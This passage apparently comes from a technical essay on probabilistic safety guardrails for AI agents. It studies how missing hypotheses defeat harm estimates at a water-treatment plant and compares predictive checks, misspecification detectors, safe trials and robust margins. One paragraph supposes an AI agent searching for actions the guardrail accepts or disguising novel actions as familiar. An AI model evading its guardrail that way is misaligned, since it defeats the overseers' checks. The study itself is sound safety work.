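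Ord and colleagues discuss a related objection, that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil. They answer that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil to the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the expected losses balance. The balance holds if one subtracts the two risks, but when comparing their log-odds, adding the same unknown risk to both sides hides a real difference between them.

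The builder could add the catch-all only to the change. With T4 missing, this would raise the excess from 0.56 to about 1.9. But it assumes that doing nothing carries no unknown hazards, which is hard to defend at a plant where someone may be trying to fix a fault.

### Letting the estimate depend on the action

A catch-all hypothesis can add information only if the harm probability it assigns varies between actions. One obvious option is to vary it with the action's novelty. If operators have changed a setting thousands of times without trouble, an unknown hypothesis that predicts harm would have to explain why the next change should be different. It would not have to explain this for a setting nobody has changed, because there is no record of safe changes.

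Suppose the catch-all has a weight of 0.05, and the listed hypotheses give two changes the same average harm probability:

| Change | Listed average | Harm probability if the catch-all is true | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A setting that operators change routinely | 0.00175 | 0.01 | 0.0022 | Accept |
| A setting that nobody has changed | 0.00175 | 0.20 | 0.0117 | Reject |

The guardrail now separates two actions that looked identical, without anyone having to think of T4. However, with such a crude novelty score, it would also reject every other first-time change. Among equally novel actions, the catch-all again only lowers the threshold.

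The invented harm probabilities of 0.01 and 0.20 also need justification. The decision depends almost entirely on the chance that the action causes harm for a reason not on the list, which is the catch-all's weight multiplied by its harm probability. A builder can try to estimate this chance directly from how often past actions caused harm that nobody had foreseen, without needing the missing likelihood.

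Slovic and colleagues report a real example of such a rate: about 1 in 300 new dams fails when the reservoir is first filled, although engineers typically didn't calculate a failure probability for new dams. If first-time changes at the plant had the same rate of unforeseen harm, the total for the configuration change would be about 0.005, and the guardrail would approve it. An estimate can be well calibrated for first-time changes in general and still lead the guardrail to approve the one change that is dangerous. A sensible builder would set C far below 0.01 for a dam.

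The record often contains no unforeseen harm, but the rate may still be above zero. After n comparable actions without a surprise, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n. For a routine change that operators have made 10,000 times, the limit is 0.0003. For the configuration change to pass with T4 missing, the limit has to be below about 0.008, which requires around 360 comparable first-time changes without a surprise. The limit is a reasonable measure of novelty because it falls as experience accumulates.

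It is hard to decide which past actions are comparable. Suppose the operators have made 400 first-time changes across the plant without an unforeseen accident, and 40 of them affected chemical dosing. If all 400 count, the upper limit is about 0.0075 and the total is just under C, so the guardrail approves the change. If only the 40 count, the limit is about 0.07 and the guardrail blocks it. But an engineer would choose the smaller group only if she suspected that the setting affected the dosing pumps, and by then she would almost have thought of T4. She also cannot always use the smallest group available, because every action belongs to some tiny group, such as changes made on the same date.

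A novelty score learned from the logs has the same weakness. If the data contain no link between the setting and the pumps, the change may look like hundreds of others. Features that don't depend on the guardrail's hypotheses would be better, such as whether anybody has ever changed this setting while the plant was running.

The record may also be misleading. A plant that closed after a serious accident no longer contributes logs, so data from working plants will make surprises look too rare, much as the Earth's survival made the collider look too safe. Human operators made the past changes, and an AI agent may propose different ones, especially if it searches for actions that the guardrail accepts. It could also learn to make a new action look familiar.

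When the records are too thin, a builder can try to limit the harm probability with arguments that don't depend on the list. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider used three such arguments in sequence. The first was that any black holes would decay quickly, the second that stable ones would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and the third that dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. At the plant, a mechanical stop that limits the pumps' output would similarly protect the water under T4 and under many hypotheses that nobody has conceived. If the stop had a 10% chance of failing under those hypotheses, independently of everything else, it would cut the unforeseen risk by a factor of ten.

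Ord and colleagues also suggest checking a risk estimate against smaller, more common accidents, which leave enough data for a test. Suppose the guardrail approved 5,000 changes and its listed hypotheses predicted 10 minor incidents, but 25 occurred. The extra 15 would suggest a rate of unforeseen minor harm of about 0.003 per change, which is a much better starting point than a guess. The rate for serious harm could still be quite different, because a fault in the dosing pumps, for example, might cause no minor incidents before it contaminated the water.

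## Checking the represented hypotheses against the data

Accident records are not the only evidence that a guardrail's list of hypotheses is incomplete. Ordinary logs can provide it too, sometimes before anything has gone seriously wrong. If every hypothesis on the list predicts data quite unlike the data the plant has recorded, the list must be missing something. The standard test for this is a *posterior predictive check*, which has five steps:

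1. Draw a hypothesis from the posterior.
2. Use it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one.
3. Calculate a *test quantity* from the simulated data, such as the number of faults.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times.
5. Find the share of simulations in which the test quantity is at least as large as its real value.

That share is the *tail probability*, or p-value. If it is close to zero, the real data would be very surprising under the listed hypotheses.

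The statistician George Box popularised a similar check in 1980, with hypotheses drawn from the prior instead of the posterior. Donald Rubin formally defined the posterior version in 1984, building on a 1967 proposal by Guttman. In *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies* (1996), Gelman, Meng and Stern extended the posterior version to quantities that depend on both the hypothesis and the data, such as the distance between the data and what each drawn hypothesis predicts.

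### Nine faults in a hundred changes

Suppose operators make 100 changes at the water-treatment plant, and every hypothesis on the guardrail's list gives each change an independent 2% chance of causing a minor fault. The engineers expect about two faults, but nine occur. Only about one in 5,000 of the simulated records contains nine or more. The engineers can conclude that the list is probably missing something, even though they don't know what it is.

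Bayesian updating would not have revealed that all the hypotheses fit the data badly. They all gave the nine faults the same probability, so updating on the faults leaves the hypotheses' weights unchanged. Bayes' rule rescales the weights to add up to one, however badly all the hypotheses fit.

Most of the weight can also move to another hypothesis that fits the data badly. Suppose half the weight had been on a fault rate of 3%. The nine faults would raise that share to 94%, which looks like successful learning. But at a 3% rate, the probability of nine or more faults is only about 0.003, so the favoured hypothesis would still be a poor fit.

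Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, center their account of Bayesian methods on the limitation that a Bayesian learner can only move weight among the hypotheses it started with. Somebody therefore has to compare its predictions with the data outside the Bayesian calculation. Gelman and Shalizi point out that physicists knew Newtonian physics had serious problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. A predictive check can similarly count against a whole list of hypotheses even when nobody has a better one.

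Their main example, from their own field, is a model of how income affected voting in American states. They first assumed that the effect was equally strong in every state, but graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that it wasn't. When they let the effect vary, they found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. After the 2008 election, the improved model also failed, and they had to expand it again.

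In a brain-imaging example from the 1996 paper, the model clearly failed the check. A scanner had sorted about six million gamma-ray detections into 22,464 bins. If the model of the scanner was right, a standard measure of misfit should have been below about 23,000, but even the best-fitting image gave about 30,000. Gelman and colleagues had no rival model at that point, but they listed possible causes to investigate, including errors in the description of the scanner and detections that were not independent of one another.

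### A missing rival that fits equally well

This check would not detect that T4, the hypothesis that the dosing pumps use the setting, is missing. Suppose all four hypotheses about the plant predict alarms on 10% of days, and the logs show 11 alarms in 100 days. The tail probability is an unremarkable 0.42 or so. Removing T4 doesn't change it, because the other three hypotheses produce the same simulated logs. If the hypotheses agree about everything the logs record, no other test quantity based on those logs would detect the omission either.

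| | Nine faults in 100 changes | T4 missing at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the listed hypotheses | All bad | Good |
| Tail probability | 0.0002 | 0.42 |
| Would adding the missing hypothesis improve the fit? | Yes | No |
| Does the check raise an alarm? | Yes | No |

A predictive check can detect that every represented hypothesis fits the data badly, but it can't detect a missing hypothesis that fits as well as a represented one. Astronomy lecture notes from the University of Maryland warn more generally that a model with an acceptable fit may still be much worse than one that hasn't been tried.

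The check can pass even when every hypothesis on the list is wrong. Hypothesis A in the earlier example put the alarm rate at 11% instead of 10%, and after two years of data it led the guardrail to approve a dangerous change. Two years at the true rate would produce about 73 alarms, compared with about 80 under A. Around a fifth of A's simulated records would have 73 or fewer, so the check would pass. The check would need roughly ten years of logs to have an even chance of detecting the discrepancy at the usual 5% level. Even then, a failed check would reveal only the small error in A's alarm rate, not the disastrous error in its prediction about the pumps.

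How strongly a passed check counts as evidence against an error depends on whether the check would have failed if the error were present. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test *severe* if it had a high probability of detecting the error. Counting faults is a severe test of a 2% fault rate if the true rate is 9%, but it has no severity as a test for T4.

Gelman and Shalizi add that even a model that passes every check is open to criticism, because it may contain quantities that the data cannot determine. They doubt that putting a prior on such a quantity resolves the uncertainty, and prefer to report the range of values that the data allow. At the plant, the range would be from 0.001, T1's harm probability, to 0.90, T4's. This would be more informative than the average, but the engineers can report it only if T4 is already among their hypotheses.

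### Why the tail probability can be too mild

An ordinary predictive check uses the data twice, first to fit the hypotheses and then to test them. This can make a bad fit look acceptable. Suppose one hypothesis about the plant left the fault rate to be estimated from the data. Nine faults in 100 changes would move the estimate to around 9%, and more than half of the records simulated from the hypothesis would then contain nine or more faults. The hypothesis would pass because its fault rate was estimated from the same count used to test it.

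*P Values for Composite Null Models* (Bayarri and Berger, 2000) gives an extreme case. The hypothesis is that four measurements come from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and an unknown spread. The test quantity is the distance of their average from zero. The tail probability never falls below 0.12, however large that distance is, because an average far from zero makes the posterior favour a wide spread, under which such an average is not surprising.

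The proposed remedy is to remove the test quantity's influence from the posterior before simulating. In the example, the tail probability then falls towards zero, as it should, when the average moves away. The correction is harder to compute, and the engineers have to repeat it for each test quantity.

Gelman disputes that using the data twice is a flaw, arguing that the tail probability is a valid posterior probability whether or not it behaves like a classical p-value. That may be enough for a researcher exploring how a model fails, but it is less reassuring to someone building a guardrail that raises an alarm at a fixed limit, who needs to know how often the alarm will fail to sound.

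Even a well-behaved tail probability is easy to overinterpret. Bayarri and Berger convert it into an upper limit on the strength of the evidence. A tail probability of 0.05 gives odds of at most about 2.5 to 1 against the model. The same formula gives a limit of over 200 to 1 for the nine faults.

A simpler remedy is to fit the hypotheses to one part of the data and test them on another. In *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) demonstrate the benefit with data from a Cauchy distribution, which produces occasional enormous values. They fit a normal distribution with a known spread and an unknown mean, and use the average as the test quantity. The fitted mean follows the observed average, so about half of the simulated averages exceed it and the tail probability approaches 0.5. The same happens when the data are normal, so the ordinary check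 cannot distinguish the two cases.

In the held-out version, the average of the new data usually lies much further from the fitted mean than expected under a normal distribution. As the amount of data grows, the probability that the check rejects the wrong model approaches one. Earlier proposals tried to correct the ordinary tail probability by comparing it with its values on simulated data. Moran and colleagues show that this doesn't help here, because the uncorrected value contains no information about the misfit. Their check also detected overfitting that the ordinary check missed in a regression with 100 variables and 50 observations.

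Moran and colleagues developed the held-out check to replace their earlier *population predictive check*. In independent work, Li and Huggins found that the earlier version did not produce the expected rate of false alarms. Moran and colleagues then proved that the defect existed and corrected it.

Splitting the data makes each part smaller, so some errors become harder to detect. The theory also assumes that the new data are drawn independently from the same source, which is seldom true of an agent's data. At the plant, holding out the most recent months would be sensible because the guardrail has to predict what comes next. A failed check might then mean that the plant has changed, but the engineers would want to know that too. Holding out data cannot reveal that T4 is missing, because the held-out logs don't contain the configuration change either.

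### Choosing a test quantity that bears on harm

A model can reproduce the total number of faults and still mispredict where they occur. Gelman and Shalizi recommend deciding which errors would ruin the inferences that matter and then choosing test quantities sensitive to those errors. The average alarm rate is a poor test quantity for a guardrail if harm depends on a few unusual changes.

Suppose 20 of the 100 changes touched chemical dosing, and all nine faults came from those 20. The hypothesis with an open fault rate passes a check on the total number of faults. But under that hypothesis every change is equally risky, so the probability that all nine faults would come from the dosing changes is about one in 11 million. A check on the number of dosing faults would clearly show the misfit.

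As with the accident records, the engineers would need a reason to group the changes by dosing. They could instead try many groupings automatically, by network segment, time of day, or whether a person or an agent proposed the change, but this also produces false alarms. If five of the nine faults had fallen among the 20 dosing changes, the tail probability would be about 0.015. Someone who tried 50 independent groupings of that size would have roughly an even chance of finding one at least as extreme by luck. The one-in-11-million result would remain highly significant after a correction for 50 attempts, but weaker patterns need confirmation from new data.

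### When the sampler meets unfamiliar data

A predictive check needs draws from the posterior, and in a practical guardrail these come from an amortized sampler. If the sampler was trained on simulated logs and the real logs look different, its draws may be wrong for reasons unrelated to the hypotheses. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper on a software package for amortized inference, contrasts this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which at least gives the correct posterior for the hypotheses it was given once it has converged. A neural network's output can differ from that posterior because of the data it was trained on. Simulation-based calibration would not reveal this error, because it tests the sampler on simulated data.

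In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) therefore test the data before trusting the posterior. Their method uses a *summary network*, which compresses each data set into a short list of numbers and is trained so that the summaries of simulated data sets tend to form a standard bell-shaped cloud. The detector measures how far the summaries of the real data lie from that cloud and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a limit. The user sets this limit from simulations to give a chosen rate of false alarms. The method doesn't require examples of real data with known answers.

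One test used a model of human reaction times, with 10% of the responses replaced by contaminants such as fast guesses. The network's median error, measured as distance from an accurate reference posterior, was 0.25 with clean data and 2.66 with fast guesses. The detector's score rose from 0.45 to 2.68. Slow responses caused smaller increases in both. This is encouraging because a user can calculate the score without knowing the error.

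They also tested whether the detector would notice a missing part of a COVID-19 model. They simulated epidemics from three altered models and allowed a 5% rate of false alarms. The results depended on how many epidemic records the detector could examine together:

| Part missing from the altered model | One record | Two records | Five records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-health interventions | 99.8% | 95.8% | About 100% |
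| The process of observing cases | 78.9% | 80.4% | About 100% |
| Carriers of the virus | 63.1% | 69.0% | About 100% |

The percentages are the shares of cases in which the detector raised an alarm. When Schmitt and colleagues applied it to Germany's reported data for March and April 2020, the score was well within the normal range, and they concluded that the model was well specified for that period. That conclusion seems too strong, because Germany supplied only one record, and with one record the detector missed the absence of carriers 37% of the time. A water-treatment plant would usually have only one history as well.

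The summary can also discard the evidence of a misfit. In a simple problem with two unknown averages, a summary of two numbers was enough to estimate them, but not to detect that the data had the wrong spread. A summary of four numbers was enough to detect this, but it made the posterior estimates more vulnerable to the error. A guardrail's summary should probably be larger than its estimates require, and include features related to harm.

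*Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) adds two later checks. It compares the posteriors from several neural estimators and treats unusually large disagreement as a warning. It also tests whether small changes to the simulator alter the conclusions. Like the comparison of separately trained samplers, the first check fails if all the estimators lack T4.

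*Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) adjusts the summary of the data when a detector raises an alarm. In its experiments, contamination too small to trigger the adjustment went uncorrected and caused a sudden drop in performance. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) instead uses real observations to learn an explicit model of how the simulations differ from reality.

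These repairs need care in a guardrail. The review *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Kelly, Warne and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as the requirement that small departures from the assumed model should cause only small changes in the conclusions. This is desirable when the departures are measurement errors. But the nine faults are also a departure from the assumed model, and a method that dismissed them as contamination would restore a reassuring estimate by ignoring the evidence of danger.

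All these detectors have the same limitation as the ordinary check. Schmitt and colleagues count a model as well specified if its simulated data are close enough to the real data. By that definition, the list without T4 is well specified, so even a perfect detector would not flag it.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm can mean that either the sampler or the hypotheses are wrong. The engineers can find out which by recomputing the posterior for the same data with a slower, more reliable method. Schmitt and colleagues suggest this local correction for the data sets their detector flags. If the recomputed posterior passes the predictive check, the sampler needs more training. If it also fails, the list of hypotheses needs to change.

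Kelly and colleagues list the usual revisions: new priors, additional data, different assumptions or a richer model. They warn against adding complexity indiscriminately. The details of the failure should guide the choice of revision. If the faults cluster among the dosing changes, the engineers should examine how those changes affect the pumps before they revise anything else. They can also focus a search for harmful hypotheses on ones that would explain the cluster.

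Finding a better hypothesis may not make the guardrail more cautious straight away. A fault rate of 9% makes the nine faults about 890 times as probable as a rate of 2% does. Under the simplicity prior, this compensates for almost ten bits of additional length. If the new hypothesis needs 20 extra bits to explain why the rate is so high, it will still have only about a thousandth of the weight of the old ones, and the estimated harm will barely change even though the check has shown that the old hypotheses fit badly. Until the revised guardrail passes the check, its harm estimates alone should not be enough to approve the affected changes.

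The engineers also need new data to test the revision. They built it to explain nine faults, so its success with those faults is weak evidence. A better test is whether it predicts the next hundred changes.

### Experiments that separate rivals

When two hypotheses make the same predictions about all the past data, the remaining option is to collect new data on which their predictions differ. Gelman and Shalizi mention experiments designed to distinguish competing hypotheses as part of the standard Bayesian picture of science. For a guardrail, such an experiment has to distinguish the hypotheses without causing the harm that the guardrail is meant to prevent.

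At the plant, the engineers could disconnect the dosing pumps from the water supply, change the setting, and watch whether the pumps respond. Suppose a response would appear with probability 0.95 if T4 is true and 0.01 otherwise, because of an occasional faulty reading. With T4's posterior at 0.03, the possible results are:

| Result | Probability of this result | New posterior of T4 | Average harm from the real change | Decision at C = 0.01 |
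|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pumps respond | 0.038 | 0.75 | 0.67 | Reject |
| The pumps do not respond | 0.962 | 0.0016 | 0.0032 | Accept |

One short test provides evidence that unlimited logs could not, and there is a 96% chance that the guardrail can then approve the change with good reason. The test is also an action, so the guardrail has to assess it first, but it should be fairly safe even under T4 while the pumps are disconnected.

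If T4 is missing, the test may not seem worth running. Researchers often choose experiments by calculating how much they would learn about the listed hypotheses from each result. T1, T2 and T3 all predict a 1% chance of a response, so neither result would change their weights, and the calculated value of the test is zero.

A builder can avoid this by requiring a safe trial of every new kind of change, whether or not the hypotheses disagree about it. If the pumps responded in two independent trials, the probability of that result under the listed hypotheses would be 0.0001, and a predictive check would raise an alarm. The engineers would learn that something was missing even if they had never thought of T4.

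The trial has to be realistic enough to show the effect. If the engineers use a simulated plant built from the same drawings that omit the link to the pumps, the simulated pumps will never respond. Even a physical test rig may lack the relevant wiring. If the trial had only a 20% chance of showing a response under T4, a negative result would reduce the average harm from 0.0287 to just 0.024, and the guardrail should still block the change.

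## Choosing how to combine harm estimates when hypotheses may be missing

Searches, predictive checks and safe trials can add hypotheses to a guardrail's list, but some may still be missing when the agent proposes its next action. Combining the remaining harm estimates more pessimistically can make up for the missing hypotheses only if the rule allows for more harm than the listed ones predict. Most conservative rules only move weight towards the listed hypotheses that predict more harm. At the water-treatment plant, if T4 (the hypothesis that the dosing pumps use the setting) is missing, the highest harm probability under any remaining hypothesis is only 0.005.

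### Where worst-case rules come from

Economists distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities, from ambiguity, where they don't. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, one urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and a second holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of red in the second urn explains this, because anyone who thinks red is unlikely there should prefer the second urn when betting on blue.

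*Maxmin expected utility*, a theory that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989, does explain it. The decision-maker considers a set of probability distributions, judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the set, and chooses the option for which that value is highest. If the second urn might contain any proportion of red, the worst-case chance of winning there is zero for either colour.

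Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe this theory as a foundation of the field they survey. Distributionally robust optimization looks for the decision x that minimises

the maximum, over all distributions P in a set 𝒫, of the expected loss of x under P

The set 𝒫 is called the *ambiguity set*. Herbert Scarf pioneered distributionally robust optimization in 1958 with the problem of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Ordinary robust optimization ignores probabilities and prepares for the worst outcome in a set, which Kuhn and colleagues warn can be too conservative in practice. Distributionally robust optimization is meant to avoid this weakness.

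For a guardrail, the loss can be one if the action causes harm and zero otherwise. The worst expected loss is then the highest probability of harm under any distribution in the set, and the guardrail compares it with C. An assessor therefore learns little from the label "robust" until she knows which distributions the set contains.

### Rules that only reweight the list

The averaging rule weights hypotheses by the estimated posterior, while the worst-case rule allows any weights on the members of the credible set. Finance offers two measures in between. *Value-at-risk* is an upper quantile. At the 95% level, it is the lowest threshold for which at least 95% of the posterior weight is on hypotheses with a harm probability at or below it. *Conditional value-at-risk* at the same level is the average harm probability over the most pessimistic 5% of the weight. According to *Probabilistically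 Robust Learning* (2022), practitioners seldom use value-at-risk because of its computational and theoretical limitations. They often replace it with conditional value-at-risk, which is never lower.

With all four hypotheses present, the most pessimistic 5% consists of T4's 3% and another 2% from T3:

(0.03 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.005) / 0.05 = 0.542

The tail average is also the worst case over an ambiguity set, which contains every reweighting of the hypotheses that multiplies no weight by more than 20. Here the worst case raises T4's weight from 0.03 to 0.60 and gives T3 the remaining 0.40, which again yields 0.542. If T4's weight were zero, the tail average would ignore T4, because every such reweighting would leave its weight at zero.

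The last column of this table gives the highest value each rule could have had if the sampler had missed 3% of the posterior, whatever the missing hypotheses predicted:

| Rule | With T4 | Without T4 | Highest possible value with 3% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0287 | 0.00175 | 0.0317 |
| 95% quantile | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0.542 | 0.005 | 0.602 |
| Worst case, α = 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 1 |

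The 95% quantile is stable when T4 is removed only because it leaves out any hazard with less than 5% of the weight, however severe. The 98% quantile would be 0.90 with T4 and 0.005 without it.

### A margin for the missing mass

Let η be the missing mass. The true mean is a weighted average of two parts:

true mean = (1 − η) × estimated mean + η × mean harm under the missing hypotheses

The last term is unknown, but a probability can't exceed one. Therefore

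true mean ≤ (1 − η) × estimated mean + η

At the plant, the right-hand side is 0.97 × 0.00175 + 0.03, or 0.0317. The true mean is 0.0287, so the bound holds, and it is quite close because T4 predicts harm with a probability near one. If the missing hypotheses were harmless, the true mean would be only 0.0017.

The bound on the mean rises with η, the missing mass, so a builder who doesn't know η exactly can use any upper limit on it and still get a valid, if looser, bound. The builder also doesn't have to guess what the missing hypotheses are.

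Tail averages can be corrected in a similar way, but the correction is larger. If the tail contains a fraction t of the weight, a missing mass of η can raise the average by up to η/t. This error is smallest for the mean, where t = 1. For the worst 5%, it is 20 times as large, so a missing mass of 3% could add up to 0.6. Once η reaches t, the missing hypotheses could fill the whole tail, and the bound rises to one.

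The worst-case rule takes the maximum over all hypotheses, which corresponds to shrinking the tail towards zero. Adding a missing hypothesis can raise the result from 0.005 to 0.90, however small its weight. T4 would do so whether its posterior were 3% or three in a billion. No margin below 1 can therefore cover the loss of a hypothesis.

A credible set excludes very improbable hypotheses. At the plant, if the missing mass is below α, no absent hypothesis could have been in the set. But for rich hypotheses, the formal guarantee can require an α below about 10⁻³¹, and no realistic test could show that a sampler's missing mass is smaller than that.

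A constant margin η for the mean, like the fixed catch-all, only lowers the threshold. With C = 0.01, a margin of 0.03 blocks every action, including those that are safe under T4, so it corrects the estimate without making the guardrail useful. With C = 0.05, both the bound and the true mean would be below the threshold, and the guardrail would approve the change, which is correct under the averaging rule.

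If a mechanical stop on the pumps prevented harm 90% of the time under any missing hypothesis, the last term would be at most 0.003 and the bound would fall to 0.0047. The guardrail could then approve the change at C = 0.01, even though 3% of the posterior would still be missing.

The 2026 rule compares log-odds, so it needs a margin on each side. The guardrail should use the highest possible harm probability for the action and the lowest possible one for the default. If the estimated harm probability under the default is 0.001, its lower limit is 0.97 × 0.001, or 0.00097. The action's log-odds of harm then exceed the default's by at most 3.5, compared with a true value of 3.4. Adding the same margin to both sides would make the action look safer relative to the default, as a constant catch-all does.

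### Where a limit on η could come from

Bengio and colleagues list conservatively correcting a learned predictor's errors as an open problem. For their 2026 design, they propose conservative margins based on the approximation error, and abstention when uncertainty is large. Abstention might never begin at the plant, because the three remaining hypotheses agree closely. A margin could work, but only if the error estimate doesn't come from the same sampler.

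One possible source is the normalising constant Z. If S is the sum of prior times likelihood over only the hypotheses found so far, then

η = 1 − S / Z

An upper bound on Z therefore gives an upper bound on the missing mass. The flow network's estimate of Z can't serve as this bound, because it can be 3% too low and make η look like zero. An independent upper bound would have to account for all the unexplored hypotheses, which is close to the branch-and-bound proof that nobody can yet carry out for rich hypotheses.

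Simulated plants with exact posteriors are a more practical source, because the builder can measure how much the sampler misses. Suppose the missing mass is below 0.005 in all of 1,000 simulated plants. The 95% upper limit on the proportion of similar plants with more missing mass than that is then about 0.003. If the builder treats that limit as the actual proportion and assumes harm is certain in those plants, the total margin is about 0.008. The bound for the configuration change is then 0.0097, just below C.

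The guardrail would approve the change, which would be a mistake at this plant because the true missing mass is 0.03. The calculation assumes that the real plant resembles the simulated ones, including any hidden links to the dosing pumps.

The limit on η also covers only hypotheses that the prior gives some weight. If the prior excludes T4, the sampler has missed nothing, so η is zero by definition. The builder then has to add a separate allowance for gaps in the prior. If the two allowances are 0.004 each, together they use about 0.008 of the 0.01 that C permits.

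### Neighbourhoods that can reach an absent hypothesis

Another approach is to build the ambiguity set around the estimated distribution. Kuhn and colleagues describe many such sets, each containing every distribution within some radius of a reference distribution. Here the reference is the sampler's weights, which are 0.619, 0.258 and 0.124 for the first three hypotheses and zero for T4.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a popular way to measure the radius, and it is a bad choice for this purpose. The set contains every distribution Q with

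KL(Q‖q) ≤ r

where q is the reference. If Q gives T4 any weight at all, this divergence is infinite. No radius, however large, includes the true posterior.

Increasing the radius moves weight towards T3 instead. At r = 2.09, the set includes the distribution with all its weight on T3, and the worst-case harm probability is 0.005, which is half of C. Increasing the radius further does not change this estimate. A builder who tested larger and larger neighbourhoods would see the estimate level off and might easily take this as proof that the approval was robust.

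A sampler that gives T4 a probability of one in a million would avoid the infinity in theory, but the guardrail builds its neighbourhood around the hypotheses it has drawn, and those would almost never include T4.

Reversing the two distributions helps because a distribution in the set defined by KL(q‖Q) ≤ r can give weight to hypotheses that the reference excludes. The true posterior is only about 0.03 away by this measure. The same divergence barely changed in response to the loss of T4 during training, which makes it a poor training signal, but this insensitivity also makes it more suitable for defining the neighbourhood.

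*Total variation* distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event, also works. The distance between the sampler's weights and the true posterior equals the missing mass, 0.03.

Both measures can give weight to T4 only if the class of hypotheses includes it, so the builder has to enlarge the class. Since nobody has thought of T4, she can add a generic member that predicts the action will certainly cause harm. The worst distribution within a total variation distance of 0.03 then moves 3% of the total weight from T1 to this new member, which gives a harm probability of 0.0317.

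A ready-made method may undo this step. Kuhn and colleagues report that most work on total variation uses a *restricted* set, which excludes anything impossible under the reference distribution. At the plant, this restriction means that 3% of the weight can move only from T1 to T3. The resulting estimate is 0.0019, barely above the original, although the radius is the same.

Optimal transport is another way to account for hypotheses missing from the list. It measures how much probability has to move and how far, so a distribution can put weight on a new hypothesis if that hypothesis is close to an old one. If distance counted the bits needed to edit one hypothesis into another, and T4 were four bits from T1, moving 3% of the probability from T1 to T4 would give a transport distance of 0.12. This is attractive because a dangerous hypothesis may differ only slightly from a safe one. But the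 guardrail would have to search all the nearby edits for harmful ones, and a distance based on something else, such as similarity of wording, might place T4 far from T1.

### Applying the neighbourhood to outcomes

The builder can avoid enlarging the class by defining the neighbourhood on outcomes instead of hypotheses. The only outcomes are harm and no harm, and the listed hypotheses already give both some probability.

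In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model in which a fraction ε of the probability comes from an arbitrary, unknown distribution. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, show that the worst expected loss in such a model, when they confine it to a bounded region, is

(1 − ε) × mean loss + ε × largest possible loss

For a harm probability, the largest possible loss is one, so setting ε = η gives exactly the margin for missing mass. Chen and colleagues allow the central distribution to be a Bayesian posterior predictive, which the averaging rule uses. They also mention that ε can be read as the probability that the information source is unreliable, and this reading covers gaps in the prior as well as in the sampler.

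A total variation neighbourhood on outcomes gives nearly the same answer. Its worst case here is the estimated mean plus the radius, or 0.0318.

Even the Kullback–Leibler divergence works when applied to outcomes, because the reference gives harm a positive probability. A radius of 0.054 is enough to include the true harm probability of 0.0287. But the margin depends on the estimated harm probability. If the listed hypotheses had put it at 0.00001, the same radius would allow a harm probability of only about 0.009, although 3% of missing probability mass could still raise the true value to 0.03. Contamination is safer because its margin doesn't shrink when the sampler assigns harm a lower probability.

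Chen and colleagues report that, in tests on inventory control, house-price prediction and text classification, their contamination sets performed better on new data than standard robust methods and took less time to solve. This is good evidence that the method is practical, but those tests involved a change in the distribution of the data, not a hypothesis that predicts the result of an action nobody has tried. Chen and colleagues also discuss choosing ε by validation, which would provide no information about T4 if the validation logs contain no similar change.

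### What caution costs

A larger ambiguity set can only raise the estimated harm, so a builder who looked only at safety would always enlarge it. But blocking a change also has a downside, which the choice of C accounts for in simple cases. Setting C = 0.01 means treating harm as 100 times as bad as blocking a change.

Suppose the guardrail assesses 100 changes, and each has its own rival like T4 with a posterior of 0.03. Approving them all would cause about 2.9 harmful events on average, which is as bad as blocking 287 changes, so blocking all 100 is clearly better. If each rival's posterior were 0.003, approving them all would cause about 0.44 harmful events on average, which is as bad as blocking 44 changes. Approving them would then be better, if the posteriors are right. The averaging rule approves them, while the worst-case rule with α = 0.002 still blocks all 100.

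This problem is made worse by the simple hypotheses Bengio and colleagues warn about, which falsely predict harm and which no amount of data removes. If 100 such hypotheses each had a posterior of 0.0005 and each predicted certain harm from a different routine action, each would add only 0.0005 to the mean harm estimate for its action. Under the worst-case rule with α = 0.0003, they would stop all 100 actions.

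When the guardrail scores outcomes by their severity, a very improbable hypothesis can have too much influence on the mean. Suppose T4 implies that the change would probably make two people ill. T4 then contributes 0.03 × 0.90 × 2, or 0.054, to the expected number of illnesses. A far-fetched hypothesis with a posterior of one in a billion, under which the change makes 100 million people ill, contributes 0.1, so the guardrail would base its decision mainly on that hypothesis.

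A simplicity prior doesn't reliably stop improbable but enormous disasters from dominating the expected harm. Ten extra bits in a hypothesis's description reduce its prior about a thousandfold, but a few extra characters can turn a million victims into a trillion. With no upper limit on the loss, the size of the imagined disaster can grow faster than its probability falls.

The contamination margin has the same problem in a more extreme form. Chen and colleagues point out that if the loss has no upper limit, any positive ε makes the worst case infinite. They therefore estimate a bounded region, the *bulk*, that contains most of the probability. They apply the contamination inside it and bound the rest of the loss separately, using an assumption about the tail.

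The method certifies the bulk using separate data from the data used to shape the region. Certifying with 95% confidence that the region contains at least 99% of the probability takes at least about 18,400 independent observations. This is reasonable for house prices, but a guardrail's worst cases may be outcomes that have never occurred. A region fitted to the plant's history could leave out mass poisoning, so the tail assumption would have to cover the outcome that matters most.

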